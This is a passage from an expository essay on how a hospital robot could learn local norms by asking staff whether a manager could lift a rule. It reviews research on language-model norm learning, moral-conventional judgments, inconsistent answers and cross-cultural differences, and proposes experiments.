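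In the same year, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, by Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas, introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews a user and then predicts the user's decisions in new cases. One task was to learn when, if ever, the user thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The answers were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples that users had written unaided, and users reported that the interview took less effort.

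Both systems predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so their scores are little guide to what a current program could do, but their methods would suit a norm learner. Under ClarifyDelphi's criterion, "Would it be all right if the manager allowed it?" is a good question if a yes and a no would lead to different verdicts. However, the program relies on its own model to predict those verdicts, so it can miss useful questions. If the model predicted that trolleys in the relatives' room would be judged callous whatever the manager said, the program would never ask, and would not learn that on this ward the rule was about the carpet.

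ClarifyDelphi asks for facts about a case, and GATE asks what one user thinks. The assistants from 2026 that weigh whether a question is worthwhile ask what a user wants done. None of these systems has to act under a rule that later changes.

### What current agents learn without asking

A robot would need to ask fewer questions if it could reliably work out norms from what it sees. NormGym, the simulated community with arbitrary norms, gives some idea of how well agents can do this. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell by only 4 percentage points, to 51.3 per cent, when it moved from the floor plan where it had learned the norm to an unfamiliar one. But Li and colleagues applied the same norm on both floor plans. A robot arriving at another hospital would first have to find out whether the staircase norm applied there.

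Li and colleagues also checked whether a model would mistake a habit for a norm. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other members of the community an unrelated habit that nobody punished. The model never named the habit as the norm, and it scored 100 per cent on six of the eight. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than learning norms in most workplaces because a public mark appeared immediately after every violation.

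The stronger models did most of their learning in the first 50 steps, then kept breaking the norm without correcting their beliefs much. People's best performance on each norm they were tested on averaged 88 per cent, and participants said they relied mainly on watching others or on both watching and their own mistakes. Training a small model on some norms raised its success on related new ones from 0 to only 13.7 per cent, and it still learned almost nothing from what others did. These agents have nobody to ask, and the norm never changes during an episode.

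In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested familiar norms instead. They gave three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) first-person images of 550 simulated scenes, each with an everyday goal such as getting across a road. The models could reach every goal by following an unstated norm, such as using the crossing, or by breaking it. They reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Compliance rose to 43.9 per cent when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8 per cent when the instructions stated the rule itself.

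The researchers also compared other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. One was NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 norms, organised by social setting, that Ziems and colleagues published in 2023. For each scene, the researchers retrieved the five entries that seemed the closest match.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
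| Five NormBank entries | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad category of norm | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint written by a small model from the image | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant people and objects | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description contained no norm, yet it helped nearly as much as the rule. Gemini evidently already had information about the norms but had not recognized that they applied. The poor result for NormBank is weaker evidence, because Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the retrieved entries were relevant and tested them with only one model. Even a perfectly matched entry would not have answered the hospital robot's main question. An entry that ties a norm to a setting may help with the elsewhere question, but it does not show who could lift the norm.

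These results matter for a robot that asks questions, because it must notice that there is something to ask about and then act on the answer. It could fail at the second step even if a nurse answered clearly and honestly. The three models broke the rule in 36 per cent of trials even when they had been given it. As the guidance became more explicit, they overlooked the norm less often, but the share of trials in which they sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the sake of the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent.

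### Could a language model answer for the nurse?

Models that know so much about norms might be able to predict a nurse's answer, which would spare her the interruption. In the trolley example, the robot takes the short cut only if a nurse says "yes", and asking her is worth 0.26. Suppose a language model first predicts her answer and, to use invented probabilities, predicts "yes" with probability 0.6 if the norm is authority-contingent and 0.2 if it is authority-independent. A predicted "yes" is then only three times as likely if the norm is authority-contingent, which is too weak as evidence to justify the short cut by itself. But the robot could ask the nurse only when the model predicts "yes", and stay out of the room otherwise. It would then ask her in 48 per cent of cases, and if her errors and the model's were independent, the plan would be worth 0.276, slightly more than always asking.

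The benefit depends on the model's reliability. If its predictions were no better than coin tosses and the robot trusted them anyway, the plan would be worth 0.13, half as much as ignoring the model. Two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution, although neither involved asking a model the authority question.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short irrelevant passages before moral questions. Some were pleasant, such as a description of a picnic, and others unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. In scenarios with one clearly better choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages reduced Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30 per cent on average. They also raised Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" about everyday acts by over 20 per cent.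 GPT-4.1, a much larger model, showed no significant change on the everyday acts. Since the other models were very small and GPT-4.1 is now old, the study provides little evidence about the size of the effect in the best current systems.

It does point to a risk that asking the model repeatedly would not remove. A robot's working notes are full of irrelevant material, such as a complaint about a smell in the linen store. If the same notes precede every query, they may skew every prediction in the same direction, in which case ten matching predictions would be little stronger evidence than one.

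The language of the question may matter too. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six leading models in nine languages to rate acts such as paying an official informally for a permit. He suspected that models would judge such acts differently in the languages of countries where institutions work badly. He found no such effect when the questions named the institutional problem openly, but when they only hinted at it, ratings varied more between languages than they did for private matters such as deceiving a friend. His planned main test, which compared the hinted and open versions, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). In the full sample, the differences between languages also did not reliably match differences between the countries' institutions.

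The variation between languages was also small. Even for the act on which they differed most, the standard deviation was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A hospital whose staff speak several languages therefore has some reason to check a model's predictions in each language, but no strong reason to expect large differences.

Before relying on predicted answers, a hospital would need to compare them with real ones. It could ask nurses the authority question about a few dozen local rules, have the model predict each reply, and count how often the two agree, separately for "yes" and "no". A model that does well on confidentiality and badly on trolleys could still save time on questions about confidentiality. Errors about local rules are more likely to go unnoticed, because the model may predict confidently even when a rule, such as one about a waiting room, barely appears in its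 training text.

### The missing experiment

A complete test of asking about authority would have a machine watch people, ask them who could change a norm, update its beliefs, and then act after somebody changed that norm. Each system above covers only part of this sequence.

| System | What it learns from | Does it ask people about authority? | Does it act after a rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
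| Olson and Forbus | Statements of norms | No, the test puts a substitute question to the program | No, it only gives verdicts |
| ClarifyDelphi | Answers about the facts of a case | No | No |
| GATE | Interviews with one user | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Others' behaviour and public penalties | No | No, the norm stays fixed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Images, with or without a hint | No | No |

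The missing experiment could take place on a training ward, with real staff, actors as patients and relatives, and invented charts, so that nobody's diagnosis is at stake. Staff would work under about 40 house rules while a robot watched. Some rules would resemble the staircase rule and others the chart rule, with as many unclear cases as possible in between. The manager would then lift a random half of the rules.

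Several versions of the robot's program would receive the same recordings and differ only in what else they had to go on.

| Version | What it has besides the recordings | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | Nothing | How far behaviour alone leads |
| Rule book | The written rules and who issued them | Whether knowing the rules is enough |
| Plain questions | Answers on whether each act is all right now, and why | Whether any conversation helps as much |
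| Authority questions | The same number of answers, including who could make the act all right | What asking about authority adds |
| Predicted answers | A language model's guesses at those answers | Whether staff need to be interrupted |
| Fixed axioms | A short list of prohibitions | Whether the programmers could have settled it in advance |

Before the manager announced anything, each version would have to specify what it would do under every possible change. This would separate what the program had learned from how well the robot carried it out, since the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two differ. After the announcement, the robot would perform each act, and the researchers would record whether anyone intervened, complained or said afterwards that it was wrong. They should count reactions only from people who had not answered the robot's questions, because a question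 can change how someone thinks about a rule.

Olson proposed two measures for his own test: the share of moral norms that a learner keeps after contrary teaching, and the share of conventions that it gives up. Both could be adapted here by using people's reactions instead of the labels in a data set. The first would become the share of acts staff still objected to that the program would have avoided, and the second would become the share of acts nobody minded any more that it would have performed. Reporting only one would be misleading, since a program that never did anything new would score perfectly on the first. The main outcome could combine them by giving each mistake a penalty agreed in advance with staff and patients, then adding a penalty for the minutes spent answering questions.

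If a robot predicted 50% of reactions correctly from watching alone, and adding authority questions raised this to 80%, testing each version on about 40 lifted rules would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lifting half of a 40-rule list would supply only 20, so the experiment would need a second ward or a longer list. The method would fail if plain questions worked just as well, since a robot could then ask for reasons instead of asking about authority. It would also fail if adults answered as the four-year-olds in the 2026 study did, with nearly the same reply for every kind of act, because the authority questions would then add almost nothing to watching.

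An easier first step would be to add to a simulated community, such as NormGym, members who can answer the authority question with realistic error rates and an authority who lifts some norms halfway through. That would show whether current agents can use the answers, but not whether people would give them.

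## Repeated measurement: why the same person answers differently

On Monday a nurse tells the robot that using the north staircase would be wrong even if the manager lifted the rule. On Thursday the robot asks again, and she says it would be fine. On one of those days, she may have failed to imagine the rule was gone. The robot may have changed its wording, so that she answered two different questions. Her answers may vary from day to day, as they can when she has no firm view. Or she may have changed her mind. The robot needs to know which happened, because it should prefer Thursday's answer for being more recent only if she changed her mind.

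No single experiment covers all four explanations. The best evidence on how people handle an imagined rule change comes from asking many people once each, and the best evidence on repeated answers comes from choices about kidney transplants.

### Failing to imagine the rule away

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, told 572 American adults about Richard, who can't decide what to wear and goes to the office in silk pyjamas. They then asked whether this would be wrong if Richard had grown up and lived in a country where everyone had agreed that such behaviour was OK. This combines the elsewhere question with a change of rule by general agreement. Nearly 20 per cent said it would still be wrong.

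The same people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short mathematical puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Those with lower scores were more likely to condemn the pyjamas in the imagined country. The correlation was weak (−0.14), but it persisted after the researchers allowed for age, sex, politics and how much attention people pay to bodily feelings. Each additional puzzle solved multiplied the odds of condemning the pyjamas by 0.71. Given the distribution of scores, this implies that roughly 27 per cent of people who solved no puzzles condemned the pyjamas, compared with 12 per cent of those who solved all three. Test scores made no difference to judgments of a student who sells counterfeit concert tickets. Even where everyone had agreed to allow it, 84 per cent of people condemned the student.

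Royzman and colleagues think that less reflective people are less able, or less willing, to set aside the norms they live under. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain much of the result, because only 1 per cent said it would be wrong in the imagined country to switch from a banana muffin to a blueberry one. Respondents were probably not worried about the disruption of changing a convention either, as with the hospital's emergency code, because everybody in that country had agreed to the change some time ago.

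A nurse who can't picture the staircase without its rule has made a mistake that a clearer question might correct. But if she can picture it and still doesn't accept that a decision by others could make the act all right, she has given her actual opinion. The experiment doesn't separate these two cases. It also compared people who had each answered once, so it can't show how often one person misreads the question on Monday and understands it on Thursday. In a smaller sample of 126 people, 13.5 per cent condemned the pyjamas in the imagined country, and the link with reflection was not significant.

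These results are more useful to the robot than those from four-year-olds. About 80 per cent of these adults accepted the pyjamas in the imagined country and 16 per cent accepted the fake tickets, a ratio of 5.2. In the trolley example, an answer this reliable would be worth 0.09. But the robot would ask only people who object, and some of the 80 per cent may never have minded the pyjamas. The ratio also depends on which moral violation is used. About 35 per cent accepted a poor man keeping the cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet, which lowers the ratio to 2.3 and makes a single answer worthless in the trolley example.

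### One question with two meanings

People who accept a past practice in the whipping scenarios may be reporting what others thought at the time, and an experiment on question wording supports this suspicion. In *Question framing effects and the processing of the moral–conventional distinction*, Margoni and Surian (2021) asked about moral and conventional violations in two ways. An "okay for you" question asked for the respondent's own opinion, and an "okay in context" question asked her to judge as if she were a contemporary of the person in the story. When a moral violation took place in a distant period or with an authority's permission, most people condemned it when asked for their own opinion but not when asked to judge as a contemporary. The wording had a similar effect on judgments of conventional violations.

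Someone can therefore reverse her answer without changing her views. Royzman and colleagues' question contained cues in both directions, since it asked for the respondent's own view but also told her that Richard had grown up in the other country. The robot's usual question, whether the staircase would be all right if the manager allowed it, contains neither cue. The nurse may give her own opinion on Monday and predict the ward's reaction on Thursday, and both answers may be true. The robot can learn from the first whether she would object, and from the second whether she expects her colleagues to. But it has to store the exact wording with each answer, or it will mistake the difference between them for a contradiction.

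The nurse may also say what makes her look good, especially if the manager is within earshot. James Blair found that psychopathic offenders tended to say even conventional violations were wrong regardless of any rule, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task and told them that half the acts were wrong even without a rule, so nobody could look virtuous by putting every act in that category. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. This fits the idea that Blair's respondents were trying to make a good impression, although the two studies also differed in whom they questioned.

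The robot can't copy this format exactly, because it doesn't know how many of the ward's norms are authority-independent. It could instead ask which of two rules the nurse would rather see broken if the manager lifted both. She would have less room to make a good impression, but she would have to choose even when she saw no difference, and the robot wouldn't learn whether she would object to breaking either rule.

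### How often people reverse themselves

To measure how much people's answers vary, researchers have to ask the same people the same question several times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between two fictional patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred across sessions, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar task with many more participants and up to three days between sessions.

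The table gives the share of answers that departed from a person's own more frequent choice for the same pair.

| Study | People analysed | Interval | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 | Up to 10 sessions in two weeks | 0.5–1% | 5–10% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | Up to 10 sessions in two weeks, each pair twice a session | 0.4–1% | 12–14% |
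| Keswani and colleagues, 2025 | 404 | 3–5 sessions in up to two weeks, each pair twice a session | Towards the lower end of 6–20% | Towards the upper end of 6–20% |

This measure understates how often two answers disagree. For the hard pairs in the second study, the averages and the spread between people imply that two random answers from the same person disagreed about one time in five. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

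The participants decided which patient should get a kidney. Nobody asked them whether an authority could make a choice acceptable, so none of these figures is an error rate for the authority question. Participants also had to choose one patient even if they were torn, and they had no personal stake in the result. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the 2025 study, only a third completed the three sessions needed for the analysis, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

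The pattern is more likely to carry over than the percentages. People rarely reversed themselves when one patient had a clear advantage and did so much more often when the choice was close. Haste doesn't seem to have been the reason, since for one hard pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Accidental selections were not the reason either. Participants in the second study could go back before confirming a choice and did so in less than 2 per cent of trials. The higher rate of reversals on close choices is a problem for the robot because it needs answers mainly about unclear norms.

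Suppose the nurse's usual view about the trolleys is as informative as before, but she departs from it at random in 14 per cent of her answers. She then says "yes" with probability 0.72 if the norm is authority-contingent and 0.21 if it is authority-independent. The ratio of these probabilities is 3.4, which is too low for a single answer to be worth anything. Asking her on two separate days and acting only if she says "yes" both times would be worth 0.14. Asking two nurses once each and acting only if both say "yes" would be worth 0.22 if their errors are independent, because the second nurse can also make up for a mistaken view that the first holds every day. If only 1 per cent of the nurse's answers were random departures, as with the easy kidney pairs, a single answer would be worth 0.23, close to the original 0.26.

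### Telling noise from a change of mind

In their 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. If answers varied only at random, the time between sessions would make no difference, so some people were changing how they decided. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others varied in no particular direction.

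The robot should not always follow a change in someone's answers, even a systematic one. A participant who stops considering a patient's obesity may have decided on reflection that it is irrelevant, or she may be tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that choices alone are a poor guide to which has happened.

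Boerstler and colleagues made a similar comparison. In their second study, models of the same person's choices in different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between sessions arose because 60 choices are too few to determine exactly how someone decides. As a control, the researchers generated choices from a fixed rule, and agreement between sessions was still only 88.6 per cent. People's own inconsistency therefore accounted for about 9 percentage points of the disagreement, and the limits of the method accounted for the rest.

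The robot has far less evidence, just a "no" and a "yes". Suppose again that 14 per cent of answers are stray. If the nurse changed her mind in between, she gives this pair of answers with probability 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If her view stayed the same, one of the answers must be stray, and the probability is 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.12. The two answers favour a change of mind by about six to one. However, if fewer than about 14 per cent of nurses go from "no" to "yes" on such a matter in three days, a stray answer is still the more likely explanation. Three "no" answers followed by three "yes" answers would favour a change by about 230 to one, but few nurses would be willing to answer six questions about a staircase.

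Unstable views also affect which questions the robot should ask next. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulated respondents to compare random questioning with two selective methods, which choose each question based on earlier answers. When answers were noisy mainly in close cases, the better of the two selective methods still learned faster than random questioning. But when the simulated person's values changed drastically and the cases had many features, both selective methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they still relied on answers from before the change.

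For example, if the nurse's first answer led the robot to infer that staff care about quiet, it might spend its next ten questions on noise. If she then changed her mind, those questions would have been about the wrong thing. Keeping a few questions that don't depend on earlier answers would be an easy precaution, though the simulations are only indirect evidence that it would work on a ward.

### Whether asking weakens the norm

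The first question may also change the second answer. If a robot asks a nurse whether charts could be read aloud, the nurse may conclude that the matter is open to discussion.

The closest evidence comes from research on robots that ask for clarification of an order. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the laboratory's computers. Half then watched a man tell the robot to knock over "the computer" and the robot ask whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The other half watched the same exchange about inspecting a computer. All participants then repeated their first rating.

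Before the second video, most people thought knocking over a computer was clearly impermissible, and the average rating was about 2. Those who then heard the robot ask which computer to knock over raised their ratings by about one standard deviation more than the other group did, a large effect. The data were about 310 times as probable if the two videos had different effects than if they had the same effect. Participants also came to think that the robot would find the act more acceptable.

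However, the man's order and the robot's question always came together, so the order alone may have made the act seem more acceptable. Hearing about the idea repeatedly may have had the same effect. The participants only rated videos, and did so immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have behaved differently or how long the effect lasted. Some may have inferred that the computers were already broken, in which case they had changed their beliefs about the situation rather than relaxed the norm.

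Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, tested a remedy. Their program checks whether each possible meaning of an order is permissible before it replies. If several are, it asks which of those was meant. If only one is, it assumes that one. If none is, it explains why it can't comply. In the test, a man alone in an office told the robot to steal the cash box when there were two cash boxes. One group heard the robot ask which box he meant, and the other heard it say that stealing either box was forbidden. Among 80 participants, those who heard the refusal rated the theft as less permissible.

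Nobody rated the theft beforehand, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm or only avoided weakening it. The video with the question also ended before the robot could refuse, which it would have done once the man had chosen a box. That refusal might have undone some of the damage. The remedy is also limited for a robot that is learning norms, because the program must already know that stealing is forbidden.

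Neither experiment tested an authority question. Asking which computer to knock over implies that the robot is ready to do it, while asking whether an act would be all right under a different rule need not imply any such plan. That gives some reason to expect a smaller effect, but these results don't show that there is none. The robot could first explain that it will keep following the present rule whatever the nurse answers, and that it only wants to understand the rule's purpose. Researchers could test whether this helps by asking one group of staff the authority question about charts and another group about something unrelated, then having both groups rate the act a week later.

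### What the robot can do about inconsistent answers

A comprehension check is the most direct remedy for misreading. Before asking whether the staircase would be all right, the robot can ask whether the rule still applies in the case it has just described. If the nurse says that it does, the robot should describe the case again and not record an answer. Attention checks alone are not enough. Both kidney studies excluded participants who failed them, and the remaining participants still reversed many answers. The robot also should not use a norm such as the one about pyjamas as a test and ignore everybody who gives the "wrong" answer, since this might exclude people who understood the question and disagreed.

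Rewording a repeated question makes it harder for the nurse to remember and copy her earlier reply. If she gives the same answer to two wordings, the robot can be more confident that neither wording produced it. But if she hears the two wordings on different days and her answers differ, the robot can't tell whether the wording or the day caused the change. The robot should therefore reword within one conversation, for example by asking for her own view and then for her colleagues' likely view, and keep the wording fixed when comparing different days.

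Spacing out the repeats mainly reduces noise. A mood or a bad shift may affect every answer on the same day, and the nurse will remember what she said ten minutes ago. Over a longer interval, though, both her opinion and the ward itself are more likely to change. A few days is a reasonable compromise for the staircase, but no study has established the best interval for authority questions. In most cases the robot would do better to ask another nurse than to ask the same one again.

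Asking for the reason is probably the most useful of these steps, because it can distinguish explanations that a "yes" or "no" can't, but it isn't foolproof. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose view Royzman and colleagues dispute, argued that people typically judge by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. A nurse who contradicted herself by accident may sincerely give a reason for each answer. The robot should therefore give more weight to a reason it can check, such as a repaired step, than to one that only sounds sensible.

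Letting people say "unsure" would remove some artificial reversals. Boerstler and colleagues point out that somebody who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time even though her way of deciding never changes. So may a nurse who has no opinion about the staircase but has to say "yes" or "no". But "unsure" is also an easy way to end a conversation with a robot. A long pause before a reply could also suggest uncertainty, but only weakly, because response times in the kidney study differed by a few seconds on average and a nurse may pause because a patient has called her.

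While the answers conflict, the robot can act cautiously by using the lift and not discussing charts in the corridor. But caution sometimes requires action. If the answers conflict over whether the robot must fetch help for a patient who has fallen, the cautious choice is to fetch it.

### A "no" followed by a "yes"

When the nurse says on Thursday that the staircase would be fine if the manager lifted the rule, the robot doesn't have to resolve the conflict right away, because the rule still stands and it stays off the stairs either way. It should first check that she understood the question and ask for her reason. After that, it should mention that she answered differently on Monday and ask what made the difference. If it began with Monday's answer, she might repeat it just to avoid seeming inconsistent.

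| What the nurse explains | Likely source of the conflict | What the robot should record |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday she thought the robot meant using the stairs while they were closed | Misreading | Thursday's answer only |
| She wouldn't mind, but on Monday she was thinking of colleagues who would | Wording | Both, as answers to different questions |
| The manager was standing next to her on Monday | A strategic answer | Thursday's answer, if they are now alone |
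| She has no idea why she said no, and doesn't much care about the stairs | Noise | "Unsure", with both answers and their dates |
| She has since learned that the rule is only there to keep the stairs clear for visitors | A change of mind | Thursday's answer as her present view, with Monday's as her earlier one |
| The steps were cracked on Monday and are now repaired | A change in the staircase, not in her view | Both answers, with the state of the steps |

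If she can't explain the difference, the robot should ask one colleague rather than question her a third time. If the manager reopens the staircase before the matter is settled, the robot could try it on a quiet errand and stop if anyone objects, because a mistake would be minor and easy to correct.

The same two answers call for more care when the question is about reading charts aloud. If the nurse said "no" on Monday and "yes" on Thursday, that would not justify trying it in the corridor, even if she sincerely reported a change of mind. The robot would hold off and first ask whether her "yes" assumes that the patient has agreed or that nobody can overhear.

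## Surveys across communities: whose answers should count

A nurse who gives two different answers may have changed her mind, but two nurses who disagree may belong to groups with different norms. Psychologists have compared such groups since the 1980s, and their results suggest that a hospital robot could easily learn one group's norms and apply them to another.

### Bhubaneswar, Chicago and unseen harm

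The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study that started the debate. In 1987, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller compared orthodox Hindus living around an old temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. They asked about practices ranging from forms of address to funeral rites. Both groups condemned a man for kicking a sleeping dog and treated the kick as a moral matter. The Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indians thought both were serious transgressions, and their answers to the follow-up questions fitted the moral pattern. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in many non-Western societies regard far more norms as moral than Turiel's theory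 allows.

Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups differed mainly in what they believed about the world. The Indians believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that might lead the widow to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this view, both groups objected to harm, but the Americans didn't believe these acts caused any.

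The two sides disagree about how to define morality, but the robot doesn't have to settle this. If a family objects to staff washing a relative's body before a prayer, the manager's permission may not remove the objection, whichever definition is right. But Turiel's reply affects how the robot should ask who would suffer. The robot has to record the respondent's own answer, which may be "my father", because it would otherwise infer from general knowledge that washing a body hurts nobody.

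### Class and city

To test Turiel's reply, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) wrote stories about acts meant to be offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, and asked respondents whether anyone was hurt. They questioned people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and much poorer Recife. People in Recife were the most likely to treat the acts as moral transgressions, and people in Philadelphia were the least likely. In all three cities, people of lower social class were more likely to do so than people of higher class, and class made much more difference than city.

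A hospital employs surgeons and cleaners, and its patients come from every class. A robot that learned "local" norms only from the doctors might miss a difference between classes in the hospital that is larger than the difference between its city and the next. But Haidt and his colleagues asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether it was all right for one country to have the custom and another not. They did not ask the authority question. Turiel's colleagues reject punishment as a test because people also punish breaches of convention. A cleaner might want somebody punished for an act and still think that a change in the law could make it acceptable. The class difference is therefore weak evidence about whether people think permission could make an act acceptable. The encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about Shweder's questions, which also included one about punishment.

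Groups may also differ in how they handle hypothetical questions, as people with different reflection scores did, so part of any gap in their answers may come from the interview rather than their norms.

In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Berniūnas and colleagues combined the two approaches. They asked whether provocative acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, harmed anybody. They also asked questions close to Turiel's about authority and about whether the act would be wrong elsewhere.

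| Research | Could an authority permit it? | Would it be all right elsewhere? | Was anyone harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidt, Koller and Dias | Not asked | Asked | Asked |
| Cross-cultural studies by Turiel's associates | Asked | Asked | Not asked |
| Berniūnas and colleagues | Asked | Asked | Asked |

Respondents still gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts that they themselves called harmless. This is better evidence against Turiel's definition than the earlier studies, though the cross-cultural question remains open according to the encyclopedia. Communities may agree more about plainly unjust acts. In all seven societies that Fessler and colleagues surveyed, most people still condemned such acts after an authority had approved them.

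### Building a question for many communities

A difference between two groups' answers means little if they have effectively answered different questions. The Developing Belief Network, an international research group that studies how children learn about religion, has tried to avoid this problem in 41 communities across 16 countries. *Working across religions, cultures, settings, and development* (Williams-Gant, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the network's interview, for children aged 5 to 13.

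The researcher describes an adult of a particular religion, usually the child's own, who breaks a norm. The child says whether this is okay, why, and how bad it is. The researcher then asks the authority question in the form "What if God said that it was okay". Finally, the researcher asks about someone outside the religion who does the same thing, so the elsewhere question is about another group rather than another place.

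Each child hears about four norm violations. The moral violation, hitting others for no reason, is the same in every community. Two religious violations vary with the community. In Lebanon, for example, Druze children hear about a Druze woman who eats pork, and Maronite children about a Maronite woman who doesn't fast before Easter. The fourth violation breaks a convention.

In the first version of the interview, that violation was wearing socks on one's hands. Members of the network pointed out that socks make it harder to hold things. A child might therefore object because the person could drop a cup, and an authority's permission wouldn't make the cup easier to hold. The answer would look authority-independent even if the child thought the dress code was entirely changeable. The network replaced the socks with wearing pyjamas or a swimsuit to work. It wanted a convention that children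 knew, that most people around them followed, that had no religious basis, and that people could break without directly affecting anyone's welfare or goals. The researchers accepted that the new item made comparisons with the first round of interviews less exact.

A robot that compared hospitals would need a similar item. A rule about the north staircase would be a poor choice if the steps were cracked in one hospital. A rule about the colour of staff badges would be better, as long as no emergency team used the colours to find a doctor.

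When the question names God, a believing child who rejects the permission probably doesn't mean that God lacks the authority to give it, as she might with a classmate. But she may mean that God would never give it. Her answer also doesn't show whether a teacher or a manager could change the norm.

Even a well-chosen item can fail if the way it is asked suits one group better than another. Williams-Gant and colleagues mention a common psychological test in which children must call a picture of the sun "night". Saying something untrue is a more serious breach of norms among the Yucatec Maya than in the United States, so the test is harder for Maya children for reasons unrelated to the ability it measures. Similarly, in a hospital where contradicting the manager is rude, staff may say that an act would be fine if she allowed it, because saying otherwise sounds like defiance. The network also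 found that children in some communities were reluctant to answer an adult's open questions with more than a few words. If porters answer "why" more briefly than doctors do, a robot shouldn't conclude that they have no reasons for the norm.

The 2025 publication is a plan for interviews and gives no results. It is a useful guide to wording, but it can't show how much the communities differ.

### What 60 per cent can hide

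Suppose the robot asks 100 members of staff whether trolleys in the relatives' room would be all right if the manager allowed them. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. (The numbers in this example are again illustrative.)

One explanation is that the staff share a view and report it badly. If each person gives the right answer with probability 0.6, independently of the others, then 60 "yes" answers and 40 "no" answers favour an authority-contingent norm by

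(0.6 / 0.4)⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰,

or about 3,300 to one. A robot that made this assumption would be almost certain that permission settles the matter.

But suppose that 60 of the staff work by day and 40 by night, and that 54 of the day staff said yes but only 6 of the night staff did. The total is the same, but the hospital now seems to have two communities. The robot should use the short cut during the day if the manager permits it, and stay out of the room at night. If it followed the overall majority, it would use the short cut every night with her permission, even though 34 of the 40 people on duty think her permission can't excuse it.

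Asking the same people again can help separate the explanations. They would repeat their answers only 52 per cent of the time if everyone answered at random with a 60 per cent chance of "yes", but about 90 per cent of the time if they had firm views and gave a stray answer one time in twenty. Comparing groups takes less effort. With five people from each shift, the robot would get at least four "yes" answers by day and at most one at night about 77 per cent of the time if the shifts differ as described, but only 3 per cent of the time if they don't differ.

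But the robot has to know which groups to compare. It could also divide staff by profession, faith, age or class, and if it tries enough divisions, one will look important by chance. So it should check any apparent split with people it hasn't yet questioned.

A real split may not be a disagreement about norms. Perhaps families sleep in the room at night, and the day staff have never considered that. Turiel's reply to Shweder would then apply here too. The robot can ask the day staff about a room full of sleeping relatives, and if they now say no, both shifts hold the same norm but had pictured different circumstances.

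Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make a related complaint about programs that detect abusive comments. A program can report that 40 per cent of people would call a comment toxic, but its designer usually also needs to know who those people are and why they object.

### One score for everybody

Many AI systems rely on the first explanation, that disagreement is noise, though no one has checked it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people choose one response from each pair they are shown. A program learns to score responses in a way that predicts these choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the standard method treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared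 standard.

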